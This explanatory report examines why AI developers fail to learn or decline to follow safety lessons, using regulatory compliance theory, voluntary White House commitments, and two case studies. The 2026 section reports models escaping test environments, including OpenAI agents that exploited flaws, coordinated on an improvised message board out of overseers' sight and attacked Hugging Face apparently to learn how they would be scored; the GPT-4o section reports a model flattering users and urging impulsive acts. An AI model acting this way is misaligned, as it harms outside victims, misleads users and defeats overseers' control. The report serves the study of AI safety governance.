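# AI developers that never learned a safety lesson and developers that rejected it

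## Why a developer might not follow a safety lesson

AI developers learn much about safety only after people start using their models. A model that behaved well in the laboratory may give dangerous instructions once a user rewords the request, or flatter someone into a bad decision. In response, the larger developers commonly test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish some of the results, filter certain outputs and watch for misuse. Much of this began as voluntary practice, and some developers still skip parts of it.

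A developer might not follow a safety lesson because it never learned the lesson or because it rejected it. In the first case, the company may never have heard of the problem that a practice guards against, or its engineers may have heard of it while the managers who approve releases did not. In the second, the company understands the problem but goes ahead without the precaution, because the precaution costs money or its leaders think it is wrong. The two companies can look identical from outside, since both may lack the same filter and cause the same harm. However, a warning helps only the company that did not know about the problem. A large enough fine can change a deliberate policy, but it will not teach a company how to build a filter.

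### Lessons, norms and departures

A *deployment lesson* is something developers learned by releasing or testing a system, such as a way it fails or a safeguard that works. *Safeguard* here means any measure that limits harmful output or action, such as training a model to refuse some requests, filters, monitoring, or limits on access. A *safety norm* is a safety practice that most leading developers follow, or say they follow, whether or not a law requires it. A lesson is normally the reason for a norm, but developers can keep following a norm after the reason no longer applies, and one company can know a lesson for a year before anyone else acts on it.

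A developer *fails to learn* when it departs from a norm because it never received the lesson, or received it but never took it into account when making decisions. It *declines to follow* when it knows the reason for the norm but departs from the norm anyway, for gain or because it disagrees.

Publishing a system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests and known risks, is a disclosure norm for developers releasing a model. The argument for it is that outsiders cannot judge a model's dangers from the product alone. Sixteen companies promised roughly this kind of reporting in voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later checked the commitments one by one.

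Blocking sexual images of real people is a norm about what a model outputs. Some users of image generators will ask for non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Wang and colleagues note that in 2024 the White House obtained separate pledges from model developers and data providers to prevent this misuse.

Isolating a model during testing is a norm for how developers run their own laboratories. To learn whether a model can break into computers, testers have to give it tools and something to attack. If the test machine can also reach the internet, the model may attack a real system, so careful testers cut the connection or build a simulated network. None of the indicators that Wang and colleagues drew from the 2023 commitments covers isolation. Its status as a norm depends on what developers say about their own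 tests, and it has less written support than system cards do.

### What 16 companies promised and what they could show

The definition of a norm includes practices that developers only say they follow, and the White House commitments show how much developers' actions can differ from their words. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments covered testing, information sharing, security and public trust. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the commitments, and searched for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

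OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The mean was 53.3%.

All 16 companies had published what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations. The average score for securing model weights, the parameters that a thief could copy and run, is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results. The difference is due to Palantir, which is among the eleven companies listed at zero in the text but has 100% in the table of scores. Fourteen companies scored full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, but many of them did so because they make neither.

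Companies scored zero wherever they disclosed nothing, though they had promised publicity for only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. A secretive firm with excellent security would therefore score badly. The scoring could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although the researchers thought that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores therefore measure what a company could show, and by that measure the signatories as a group had kept about half of their commitments.

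The scores also don't show why a practice is missing. Every one of these companies had signed the text, so none could claim never to have heard of it. But the people who prepare releases may never have been told about the commitment, or the company may have thought the work too expensive or pointless. It's also possible that the commitment didn't fit the company or was too vague. Wang and colleagues point out that pledges to protect model weights made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models, and that phrases like "protect children" left unclear what anyone had to do.

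There is also the question of who wrote the norms. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. Since both groups of 2023 signatories had more than 15 months to publish evidence, Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first signatories' existing business practices. If they are right, the leading firms promised in part to go on doing what they already did. A norm of that kind costs the leaders little and their rivals rather more, and it makes the leaders look responsible. A newcomer that ignores it may be rejecting a competitor's way of doing business and no lesson about harm at all. (xAI, the maker of Grok, was not among the 16, though it signed a similar set of commitments at the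 AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.)

This objection is a good reason not to treat every departure from a norm as a fault. It is much weaker against a particular norm, because one can ask what harm the practice prevents and whether the reason for it would still hold if the smallest firm in the industry had proposed it. Blocking sexual images of real people is easily justified this way, since the person in the picture has the same interest whoever sells the model. Isolation during testing is justified too, because it protects strangers whose computers have nothing to do with the test. System cards are a more mixed case, because they inform the public, but a long one is easier to produce for a company that already employs a large safety staff.

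### Three reasons for breaking a rule

Regulators of older industries have long had to work out why firms break rules. In the late 1970s two American researchers, Robert Kagan and John Scholz, interviewed inspectors of food, workplaces, air pollution, trucks and nursing homes, and managers at about twenty firms, from steel foundries to dairies. They found three explanations in these interviews.

The first reason is incompetence. The firm would comply if it could, but its managers don't know the rule, or head office knows it but the plant never puts it into practice. Such a firm needs education, so the inspector does best to act as a consultant.

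A developer might also ignore a safety lesson out of economic calculation. Kagan and Scholz used the term "amoral calculator" for a firm that breaks a rule when doing so is profitable. In the simplest version, if the gain from a violation is *B*, the chance of getting caught is *p* and the penalty is *F*, the firm violates whenever *B* is greater than *p* × *F*. The response is deterrence, which means raising *p* or *F* until *p* × *F* is at least *B*.

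A firm may also resist a rule on principle because it thinks the rule is unreasonable. Such a firm is a "political citizen" in their vocabulary. The regulator then has to negotiate with it, which includes explaining the rule and sometimes conceding that it is a bad one.

They mainly warned that enforcement built on only one of these explanations does harm when a violation has another cause. One of their examples was California's air pollution board. Under new leadership, the board abolished a committee through which industry had given technical advice, and it pressed local officials for more formal enforcement. Political opposition grew, and firms began to fight the regulations on legal and technical grounds. Scholars of regulation still use the argument. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, accept that a regulator wastes effort by starting with advice, the bottom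 step of the "enforcement pyramid", when the firms causing the problem are known to ignore advice.

Kagan and Scholz had a plausible theory with good anecdotes, but they described their work as exploratory. They had not sampled agencies and firms systematically and did not claim that the answers were representative. Later researchers tested parts of the theory, mostly on nursing homes.

*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) compared Australian nursing homes by the attitude of the teams that inspected them. Homes complied markedly better after visits from teams that believed in disapproving of the violation while treating the home as a member in good standing that could put things right. Compliance worsened by about the same amount after visits from teams inclined to stigmatise violators, and tolerant teams had results in between. This shows that a response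 can backfire, but not that the damage came from a mismatch between the response and the home's reason for violating, because the study grouped homes by their inspectors' attitudes and not by their own motives.

Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, found only limited evidence that firms weigh expected penalties when deciding whether to comply. They interviewed 410 chief executives of nursing homes and compared their answers with the homes' official compliance records. Executives' estimates of the chance of detection, which is part of *p* in the inequality above, predicted compliance to some extent. Their estimates of the likelihood of punishment and of its severity, *F*, did not. But these were small organisations facing a narrow range of sanctions, so the results don't show how an AI developer worth many billions would respond to a heavy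 fine.

Among AI developers, incompetence corresponds to failing to learn a safety lesson, while calculation and disagreement both correspond to declining to follow it. The firms that Kagan and Scholz described were breaking the law, but a developer that departs from a voluntary norm may be breaking no law, and may even be right. Saying that a developer declined to follow a norm describes what it knew and chose, without implying that it chose badly.

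### Four questions for sorting a case

Outsiders cannot observe a company's reasons. They can usually establish some of the circumstances, and four questions bring out the ones that matter:

1. Was the lesson available when the company made its decision?
2. Did anyone in the company know it?
3. Was a workable safeguard within reach?
4. What did the company do after harm occurred?

The first question is whether the lesson was available, because a developer cannot ignore a lesson that does not yet exist. If a failure is new to the whole industry, other companies will learn from the one that suffers it, and neither "never learned" nor "rejected" describes that company. One of those labels can apply if a competitor had already publicly reported the same failure, or if the company had signed a pledge, which is about the clearest proof that the lesson was available.

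It is harder to establish whether the company knew about a danger. A large developer employs people who have read nearly everything on the subject, but they may not be the people who make the decisions. If a tester understood the danger and the person who approved the release never heard about it, the company failed to learn the lesson. If the warning reached the person who made the decision and that person went ahead, the company rejected the lesson. Internal messages, minutes and the accounts of former staff are better evidence of this than public statements.

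If a company with similar resources was already using a safeguard, a developer cannot claim that adopting it was impossible in practice, and the question becomes what it would have cost. If no safeguard worked for anyone, the developer could still have delayed or narrowed the release, so the lack of a technical fix does not by itself show that the developer had no choice.

What a company does after the harm is often the best-documented part of a case. A company that misunderstood the danger has no policy to defend, so one would expect it to stop the harm, explain the mistake and change the procedure that let it through. A company that knowingly accepted the danger is more likely to defend its choice, or to repair only as much as its critics force it to. But a quick repair proves little, because a company may make one only while it is being watched. *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), by John Braithwaite,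 Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, describes nursing-home managers who meet the standard when an inspector is present and stop once the inspector has gone. The company's conduct six months later, when nobody is asking about it, is better evidence of whether it had misunderstood the danger or accepted it.

In a hypothetical case, a young company releases a capable model without a system card. Larger competitors routinely publish system cards, and the company's staff had discussed writing one, so somebody there knew about the practice. If the company had run safety tests, writing up the results would have taken a few days, so not publishing them looks like a decision. If it had run no tests, that is a bigger problem than the missing system card, and the same questions apply to the tests. A journalist then asks for the results. The company might reply that system cards are just for show,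 which would show that it had rejected the lesson, whether or not its argument is sound. Or it might publish the results within a week and do the same for its next model, in which case it would remain unclear whether it had first rejected the lesson or never learned it.

### When the reasons run together

The scheme assumes that people can tell the reasons apart, and research on nursing homes gives reason to doubt this. In 1994, Valerie Braithwaite and three colleagues tested Kagan and Scholz's three types on Australian homes and their regulators. Baldwin and Black cite the result as evidence that the three reasons are not distinct, and mention that the British tax authority worked with seven types of response. *Regulating Aged Care* calls the typology elegant but says Australian nursing-home regulators did not think in its terms. Valerie Braithwaite's later work replaced it with five "motivational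 postures" towards a regulator: commitment, capitulation (doing only what the letter of the rule requires), resistance, disengagement and game-playing. *Regulating Aged Care* adds that the same manager takes up all five at different times, and that an organisation can hold several at once.

In the same spring, a developer may publish exemplary system cards, leave a test machine connected to the internet by mistake and refuse on principle to filter political jokes. Such a mix is a serious objection to calling the whole company an amoral calculator or incompetent, but a much weaker objection to judging a single decision. An investigator can look up who configured the test machine and what they knew. The nursing-home researchers' findings also suggest that reasons matter once they are known. Fair treatment improved later compliance among managers who openly resisted the regulator, but had no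 such effect among disengaged managers.

A developer can have mixed motives for a single decision. Kagan and Scholz noticed that businesspeople who had broken a rule for money sometimes persuaded themselves afterwards that the rule was unreasonable. An investigation makes motives even harder to judge. *Regulating Aged Care* reports research on tax schemes in which all five postures grew stronger during an enforcement crisis, so a company under scrutiny may become more sincere about safety and more defiant at the same time. It will therefore often be hard to tell whether a developer ignored a lesson for gain or because it disagreed. It is easier to tell whether a developer failed to learn the lesson or declined to follow it, because that depends on what the decision-makers knew, which records show better than they show motives.

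The hardest cases to classify are companies that deliberately avoided learning a safety lesson. A director of nursing told the researchers in 1989 that backward homes in New South Wales stayed away from industry associations and professional meetings out of embarrassment: "They don't want to reveal to their peers that they're not keeping up." Such a home doesn't know the lesson, but it chose to avoid the places where it might have learned it. Here too, it helps to classify each decision separately. The home may have rejected a chance to learn when it skipped the meetings, and later given poor care because it had never learned the lesson.

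## Security tests that reached real systems at several developers in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the computers of real organisations during security tests. Such tests are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide secret data in the network of a made-up company and instruct the model to break in and fetch it. Testers often switch off the public version's safeguards to measure the model's full ability. The main protection for outsiders is then the isolation of the test machine.

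The four companies are rivals with large technical staffs, and they had similar accidents within a few months of one another. The safety lesson seems not to have spread from one company to another, and the dates partly support this explanation. However, some people at OpenAI had seen signs of the danger and let the tests continue.

### When each developer knew

The first case became public on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on its own machines. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes break-ins at three organisations. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported another case, from a test that an outside contractor had run. Meta confirmed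 a case the next day, after a press report.

Google was the last to confirm its case, on 18 September. It did so only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

| Developer | When it happened | When the developer learned | Whom it told | When the public learned | Delay from test to public |
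|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May | Late July at the latest | The three organisations and the authorities, dates not published | 18 September | 110 to 140 days |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | The contractor and the affected organisations on 27 July (one not yet reached) | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Meta | Not published | Late July, from the contractor | Not published | 5 August | Unknown |
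| OpenAI, contractor's test | Not published | 29 July, from the contractor | Not published | 4 August | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July | 10 days from the first day |

Anthropic made the break-ins public six days after finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days before it was found. The two victims Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed either. Nearly all of Anthropic's delay therefore came from not looking for break-ins.

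Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July, when no one had yet connected it with OpenAI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, after an alert about activity inside its own network, OpenAI worked out that its models had carried out the attack.

For most of the delay, Google knew about the incidents but did not disclose them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the contractor told all the affected developers in late July. Even if Google first learned of the incidents then, it knew for about seven weeks before the public did.

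### One contractor and two other causes

Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, ran the tests in the Google, Anthropic and Meta cases and in OpenAI's contractor case. It had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. ComplexDiscovery lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients, so competitors were using the same company to test their models.

In the best-described fault, Irregular invented a company for models to attack, and the name matched a real website. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but the machines were online. In most runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a few it looked further, found the real company and attacked it as if it were part of the exercise.

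Such runs were rare. Anthropic found six among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations and reports that the trouble usually came late, after hundreds of steps. The logs are full of attacks by design, so an alarm that reacts to attacks goes off constantly. All this explains why nobody found the problem by chance, but it is also a reason to have checked the connection before starting.

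Irregular argues that all the disclosures concern one issue, from a single test scenario, and are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic's account contradicts the claim of a single scenario, because its three break-ins came from three different fictional set-ups. In one of them, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record for its article *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The evidence supports Irregular's claim that the break-ins had a common cause, a connection that should have been closed, but each victim suffered a separate break-in.

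OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by another route. Their test machines had no open connection and could only fetch software through an internal service. The models escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research reconstructed what followed. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents (copies of a model working on tasks with software tools) apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as set, and METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test would score them.

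A third cause was internet access that testers granted deliberately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had given models this access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The models went beyond the simulated network in 19 recorded events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving another developer's models. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as one of the models involved. AISI said it had found no resulting harm.

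### What the developers had missed and what they had accepted

Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before the July review. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. A false statement about internet access ruins a test because it makes the model treat real systems as part of a simulation, so Anthropic had no reason to include one knowingly. Anthropic also stopped all its cyber tests on the day it first saw suspicious records.

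Anthropic did not know about the fault, but everyone involved knew that a test of this kind should run offline, which is why the instructions said that it did. Nobody checked that it was offline. Anthropic itself lists ordinary precautions that could have caught the error: testing every path to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live and reading more of the records afterwards. Irregular mentions that clients typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, which may have left too little time for such work, although nobody has shown that it did. On the present evidence, this was a failure to learn, because a known lesson had not become part of the procedure.

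OpenAI had far more warning. Its technical report, published on 26 August, gives the sequence of events. By 26 May, agents in training had got onto the internet without permission. At about that time, an internal team saw an instance of this, as well as activity on an earlier message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a security test and the message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the software service had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again by the next day.

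So someone at OpenAI had seen agents get out six weeks before the July escape. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. If that is accurate, the lesson didn't reach those leaders even though neither competition law nor commercial secrecy prevented people from sharing it within the company.

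The advice of 27 June is harder to excuse as ignorance, because the people who gave it had already identified the message board, though they may have thought the activity was confined to OpenAI's own network. The restart on 7 July looks more like an accepted risk. OpenAI had discovered two days earlier that agents could take over part of the test environment, but it didn't know that the same service had other flaws. The record supports the conclusion that OpenAI chose to run a risk it had underestimated, but not that it chose to let a model attack Hugging Face.

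Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them, but it draws on OpenAI's report. METR's work did not cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so it cannot settle whether that account is accurate. Still, OpenAI would be unlikely to include the 27 June advice if it were inventing a flattering history. It also concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

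Google's test went wrong in the same way as the other Irregular tests, and nothing published suggests that Google knew. But it deliberately kept silent afterwards. Google said that it didn't need to announce the matter because its Gemini model had stopped by itself each time, so its safety checks had worked. By early August three competitors had published similar cases, and Anthropic had publicly urged other developers to review their tests. Google knew of this practice and declined to follow it. Its reason is weak because it covers what the model did after getting in, but not why a test machine was online. In Google's favour, Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Google security executive Heather Adkins as saying that the company had made sure the three organisations knew.

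### Would an earlier warning have prevented the later break-ins?

Nobody noticed the earliest known break-ins when they happened in April, so nobody could have sent a warning then. A fair test requires assuming that Anthropic or Irregular had been reading the records as they came in.

In that case, notifying Irregular alone would probably have fixed most of the problem, without any need to tell the other developers. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it resolved the issue before Anthropic's public notice on 30 July. If Irregular had made the repair as quickly in April, Google's May test would have run on a closed machine, as would any later test for Meta or OpenAI in the same environment.

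The same warning, about a contractor's open connection, would have done little to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI's models got out through flaws in software on OpenAI's own machines, and the warning wouldn't have revealed those flaws. The warning might have made somebody take the late-May observation more seriously, but that is a guess.

If OpenAI had told its competitors in late May what its internal team had seen, Anthropic might have found its April break-ins around the start of June. This rough estimate assumes that Anthropic would have responded as quickly as it did in July, when it found its break-ins three days after OpenAI's public notice. The OECD incident monitor's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates Anthropic's incidents from April to July, which suggests that some could still have been avoided, although the summary is machine-written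 and the end date is not certain. Google's test would almost certainly have ended before the warning.

That estimate is generous, because Anthropic was reacting to a break-in at a well-known company. It might have acknowledged a report that a competitor's agents had been leaving each other notes and getting online without searching 141,006 records in response.

AISI's experience is also evidence that a warning may not prevent these incidents. Its test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public notice, and the models still went out of bounds. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so advice to look for an accidental connection would not have helped them. They had not told the models which uses of that access were permitted, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. AISI's security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, and staff contained it within about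 an hour.

An early warning could therefore have prevented several of the later break-ins if it had described the specific fault and reached the people running the machines. There is no good evidence that it would have prevented the most serious one.

### How a warning gets from one developer to another

Before a warning can help, someone has to notice the problem and think it matters outside the company. The company then has to agree to release the information, and the recipient has to pass it to whoever can act on it. OpenAI's late-May observation seems to have stalled before reaching even the company's own incident responders.

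Developers have a private channel for such warnings. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to make it easier to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities in advanced models. The members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which included all four developers in this case. The announcement named the kinds of information to share but set no public deadline for reporting an incident. An agent's ability to escape from a test machine would seem to count as a worrying capability. A contractor's configuration error fits the categories less well, and a member might reasonably have thought it was a matter for the contractor.

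Neither Anthropic's account nor Irregular's mentions a warning through the Forum. The Forum may have carried unpublished messages, but the known ones were sent through other channels. The agreement was between developers, so it did not include AISI or Irregular, whose machines needed repair. xAI and the Chinese developers were also outside it.

A shared contractor can warn developers of a fault sooner, because it sees the same environment fail for several clients. Two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's own case and mentioned related incidents at other developers. However, a contractor depends on its clients' confidence, and Irregular refused to tell The Record whether clients other than Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were affected. Later in August it said it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment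 until weeks after that, so either Irregular did not regard Google as relevant or the statement was wrong.

Publication reaches everyone, including companies that belong to no association and share no contractor. It also produced the clearest success in this case, when OpenAI's short notice of 21 July was enough to prompt Anthropic's search within two days. The technical report came 36 days later, and its detail is more useful for redesigning a test environment than for deciding to inspect one.

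Each route has legal limits. Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids rivals from coordinating on matters such as prices and output, and exchanging confidential business plans can itself cause legal trouble. Asking a competitor to check its contractor's connections is harmless. A fuller warning might reveal what an unreleased model can do and when its maker hopes to sell it, so a cautious lawyer will shorten or withhold it. The law allows a narrow technical warning, but writing one takes time.

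Liability matters more here, because a developer that warns someone about a break-in also admits to it. About five weeks after OpenAI's first notice, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Irregular, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did not answer The Record's questions about whether victims were considering legal action or the police had been in touch. Google kept quiet and so avoided such questions until September, though this does not prove that liability was its motive.

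Anthropic withheld most of its test records to protect the victims and promised to release one with light redactions. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unredacted records, but OpenAI could protect itself by removing non-public information from what they published. METR said that its text disclosed any removal important to its conclusions. It also admitted that, while drafting and editing, it worried that a severe report would discourage other developers from inviting investigators in.

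A legal duty to report would take some of these choices away from the developer. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, which it defines broadly as any event that weakens a claim in the security case for a system. Under such a rule Anthropic would have had to report by 25 July, and OpenAI arguably in late May, since unauthorised internet access weakens a claim that a model is contained. But because the deadline runs from discovery, the rule would not have shortened the three months in which Anthropic had the records and hadn't looked at them. Competitors would have benefited only if the agency passed the warning on.

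### What the developers changed

OpenAI blocked the test behind the Hugging Face break-in and removed the faulty software service from its test environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible. Its longer-term plan includes several independent barriers around each test, more automatic monitoring of the reasoning models write as they work, and a central process for handling incidents. The central process addresses the failure of late May, when one team saw the danger but the people who later had to deal with it were unaware of it. OpenAI also promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on internet access, when to stop a test and whom to notify.

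Anthropic said that it would monitor test records continuously and check contractors more rigorously. The OECD entry also lists a temporary halt in training and a reorganisation. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, after a researcher resigned over safety. Either the July review missed this incident or the changes did not prevent it.

*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded human review and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also wants names checked again before each run, because a real company can take a fictional company's name after the test is written, and it is preparing a paper on good practice for the whole industry. Woodward objected that Irregular's account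 included no dates, no named people responsible for the repairs and no criteria for outsiders to judge them.

The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigators to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes of such incidents. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

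## OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and started withdrawing it four days later because the updated model flattered users. Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the facts or their interests, and had published on it by 2023. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. But OpenAI ran no tests designed to measure it before the release.

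People at OpenAI knew of the danger before the company acted on it, as with the Hugging Face break-in a year later. In this case, OpenAI also explained why it released the update anyway.

### How the update got through

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

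OpenAI trains such an update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a simplified form, the total reward for an answer is

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

where each *r* is a score for one quality, such as correctness, safety or how much users like the answer, and each *w* is the weight OpenAI gives it.

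The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This could encourage flattery even if the older scores stayed the same, because an answer that lost a little on correctness might now gain more from users' approval. The update also added newer data and changed how the model used memory, so the buttons may not have been the only cause. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

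The combined model then went through the usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared test questions | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No figures in OpenAI's account |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some felt it was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
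| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy test | | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but OpenAI had not turned any of this work into a launch test. The expert testers were more worried about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few experienced people had vague misgivings. It released the update, citing trial users' favourable reaction.

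OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after watching the reaction, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Besides praising people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

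### What researchers had published by 2023

The most relevant study came from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

In one test, researchers asked a factual question, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. The assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, the user hinted at a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy by up to 27% for Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 was affected least. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it. All these models are several generations old, so the figures don't describe current ones.

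Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They labelled each pair by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and people also favored truthful answers.

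Two months earlier, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) had reported that larger versions of Google's PaLM model, and versions trained to follow instructions, were more likely to echo users' opinions. It also proposed a remedy that takes little compute, which is to add training examples in which the right answer doesn't depend on what the user thinks.

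Nobody could have predicted from these papers that a thumbs-up button would make GPT-4o too flattering. Anthropic's comparisons came from hired raters, and when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers to score well on a model of those raters' preferences, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) has since narrowed the claim further, reporting that people's preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Still, the 2023 work gave any developer that trained on human approval a good reason to check for flattery, and Sharma and colleagues had released their tests for others to run.

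### The step that failed

In this episode, OpenAI lacked what management researchers call absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's success at innovation depends on this ability, which they thought came largely from what the firm already knew.

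OpenAI's Model Spec already warned against sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related problems, so the company had recognised the lesson and at least begun to absorb it. It did not apply the lesson to release decisions, because the people making them had no sycophancy score to look at and no rule that let this kind of poor behaviour stop a launch.

A company full of experts can fail in this way because a firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that it also depends on knowledge passing between departments, including those far from where it entered the firm, and they thought this required some shared vocabulary. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off, and its researchers had a name for the problem. A researcher who knew the subject might have measured the problem within days of hearing from the testers,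 though OpenAI doesn't describe how much the two groups talked.

The theory of absorptive capacity fits safety lessons imperfectly, because it concerns knowledge that makes a firm money, which the firm normally wants to apply. A company may not want to apply a safety lesson. A test for flattery, for example, might block an update that users like. If the company doesn't apply the lesson, absorptive capacity alone is not enough to establish whether it was badly organised or unwilling.

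### Ignorance or choice

There is a good case that OpenAI had not learned the lesson. It never measured sycophancy in this update, so it didn't know how bad the problem was. Its testers warned about the model's tone, but the people who approved the release may not have connected this warning with the research on sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, although trial users had liked it, and admitted that the launch had been "the wrong call". It promised to consider blocking future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials go well.

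On the other hand, OpenAI received a warning and overruled it. It could easily have left the old version running while someone investigated. Its evidence for going ahead was that people liked the product, which is also what its business depends on. Of the three reasons for breaking rules, this looks a little like calculation. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update is only weak evidence against that reading, because users were already complaining in public and OpenAI would have lost some goodwill by leaving the model in place.

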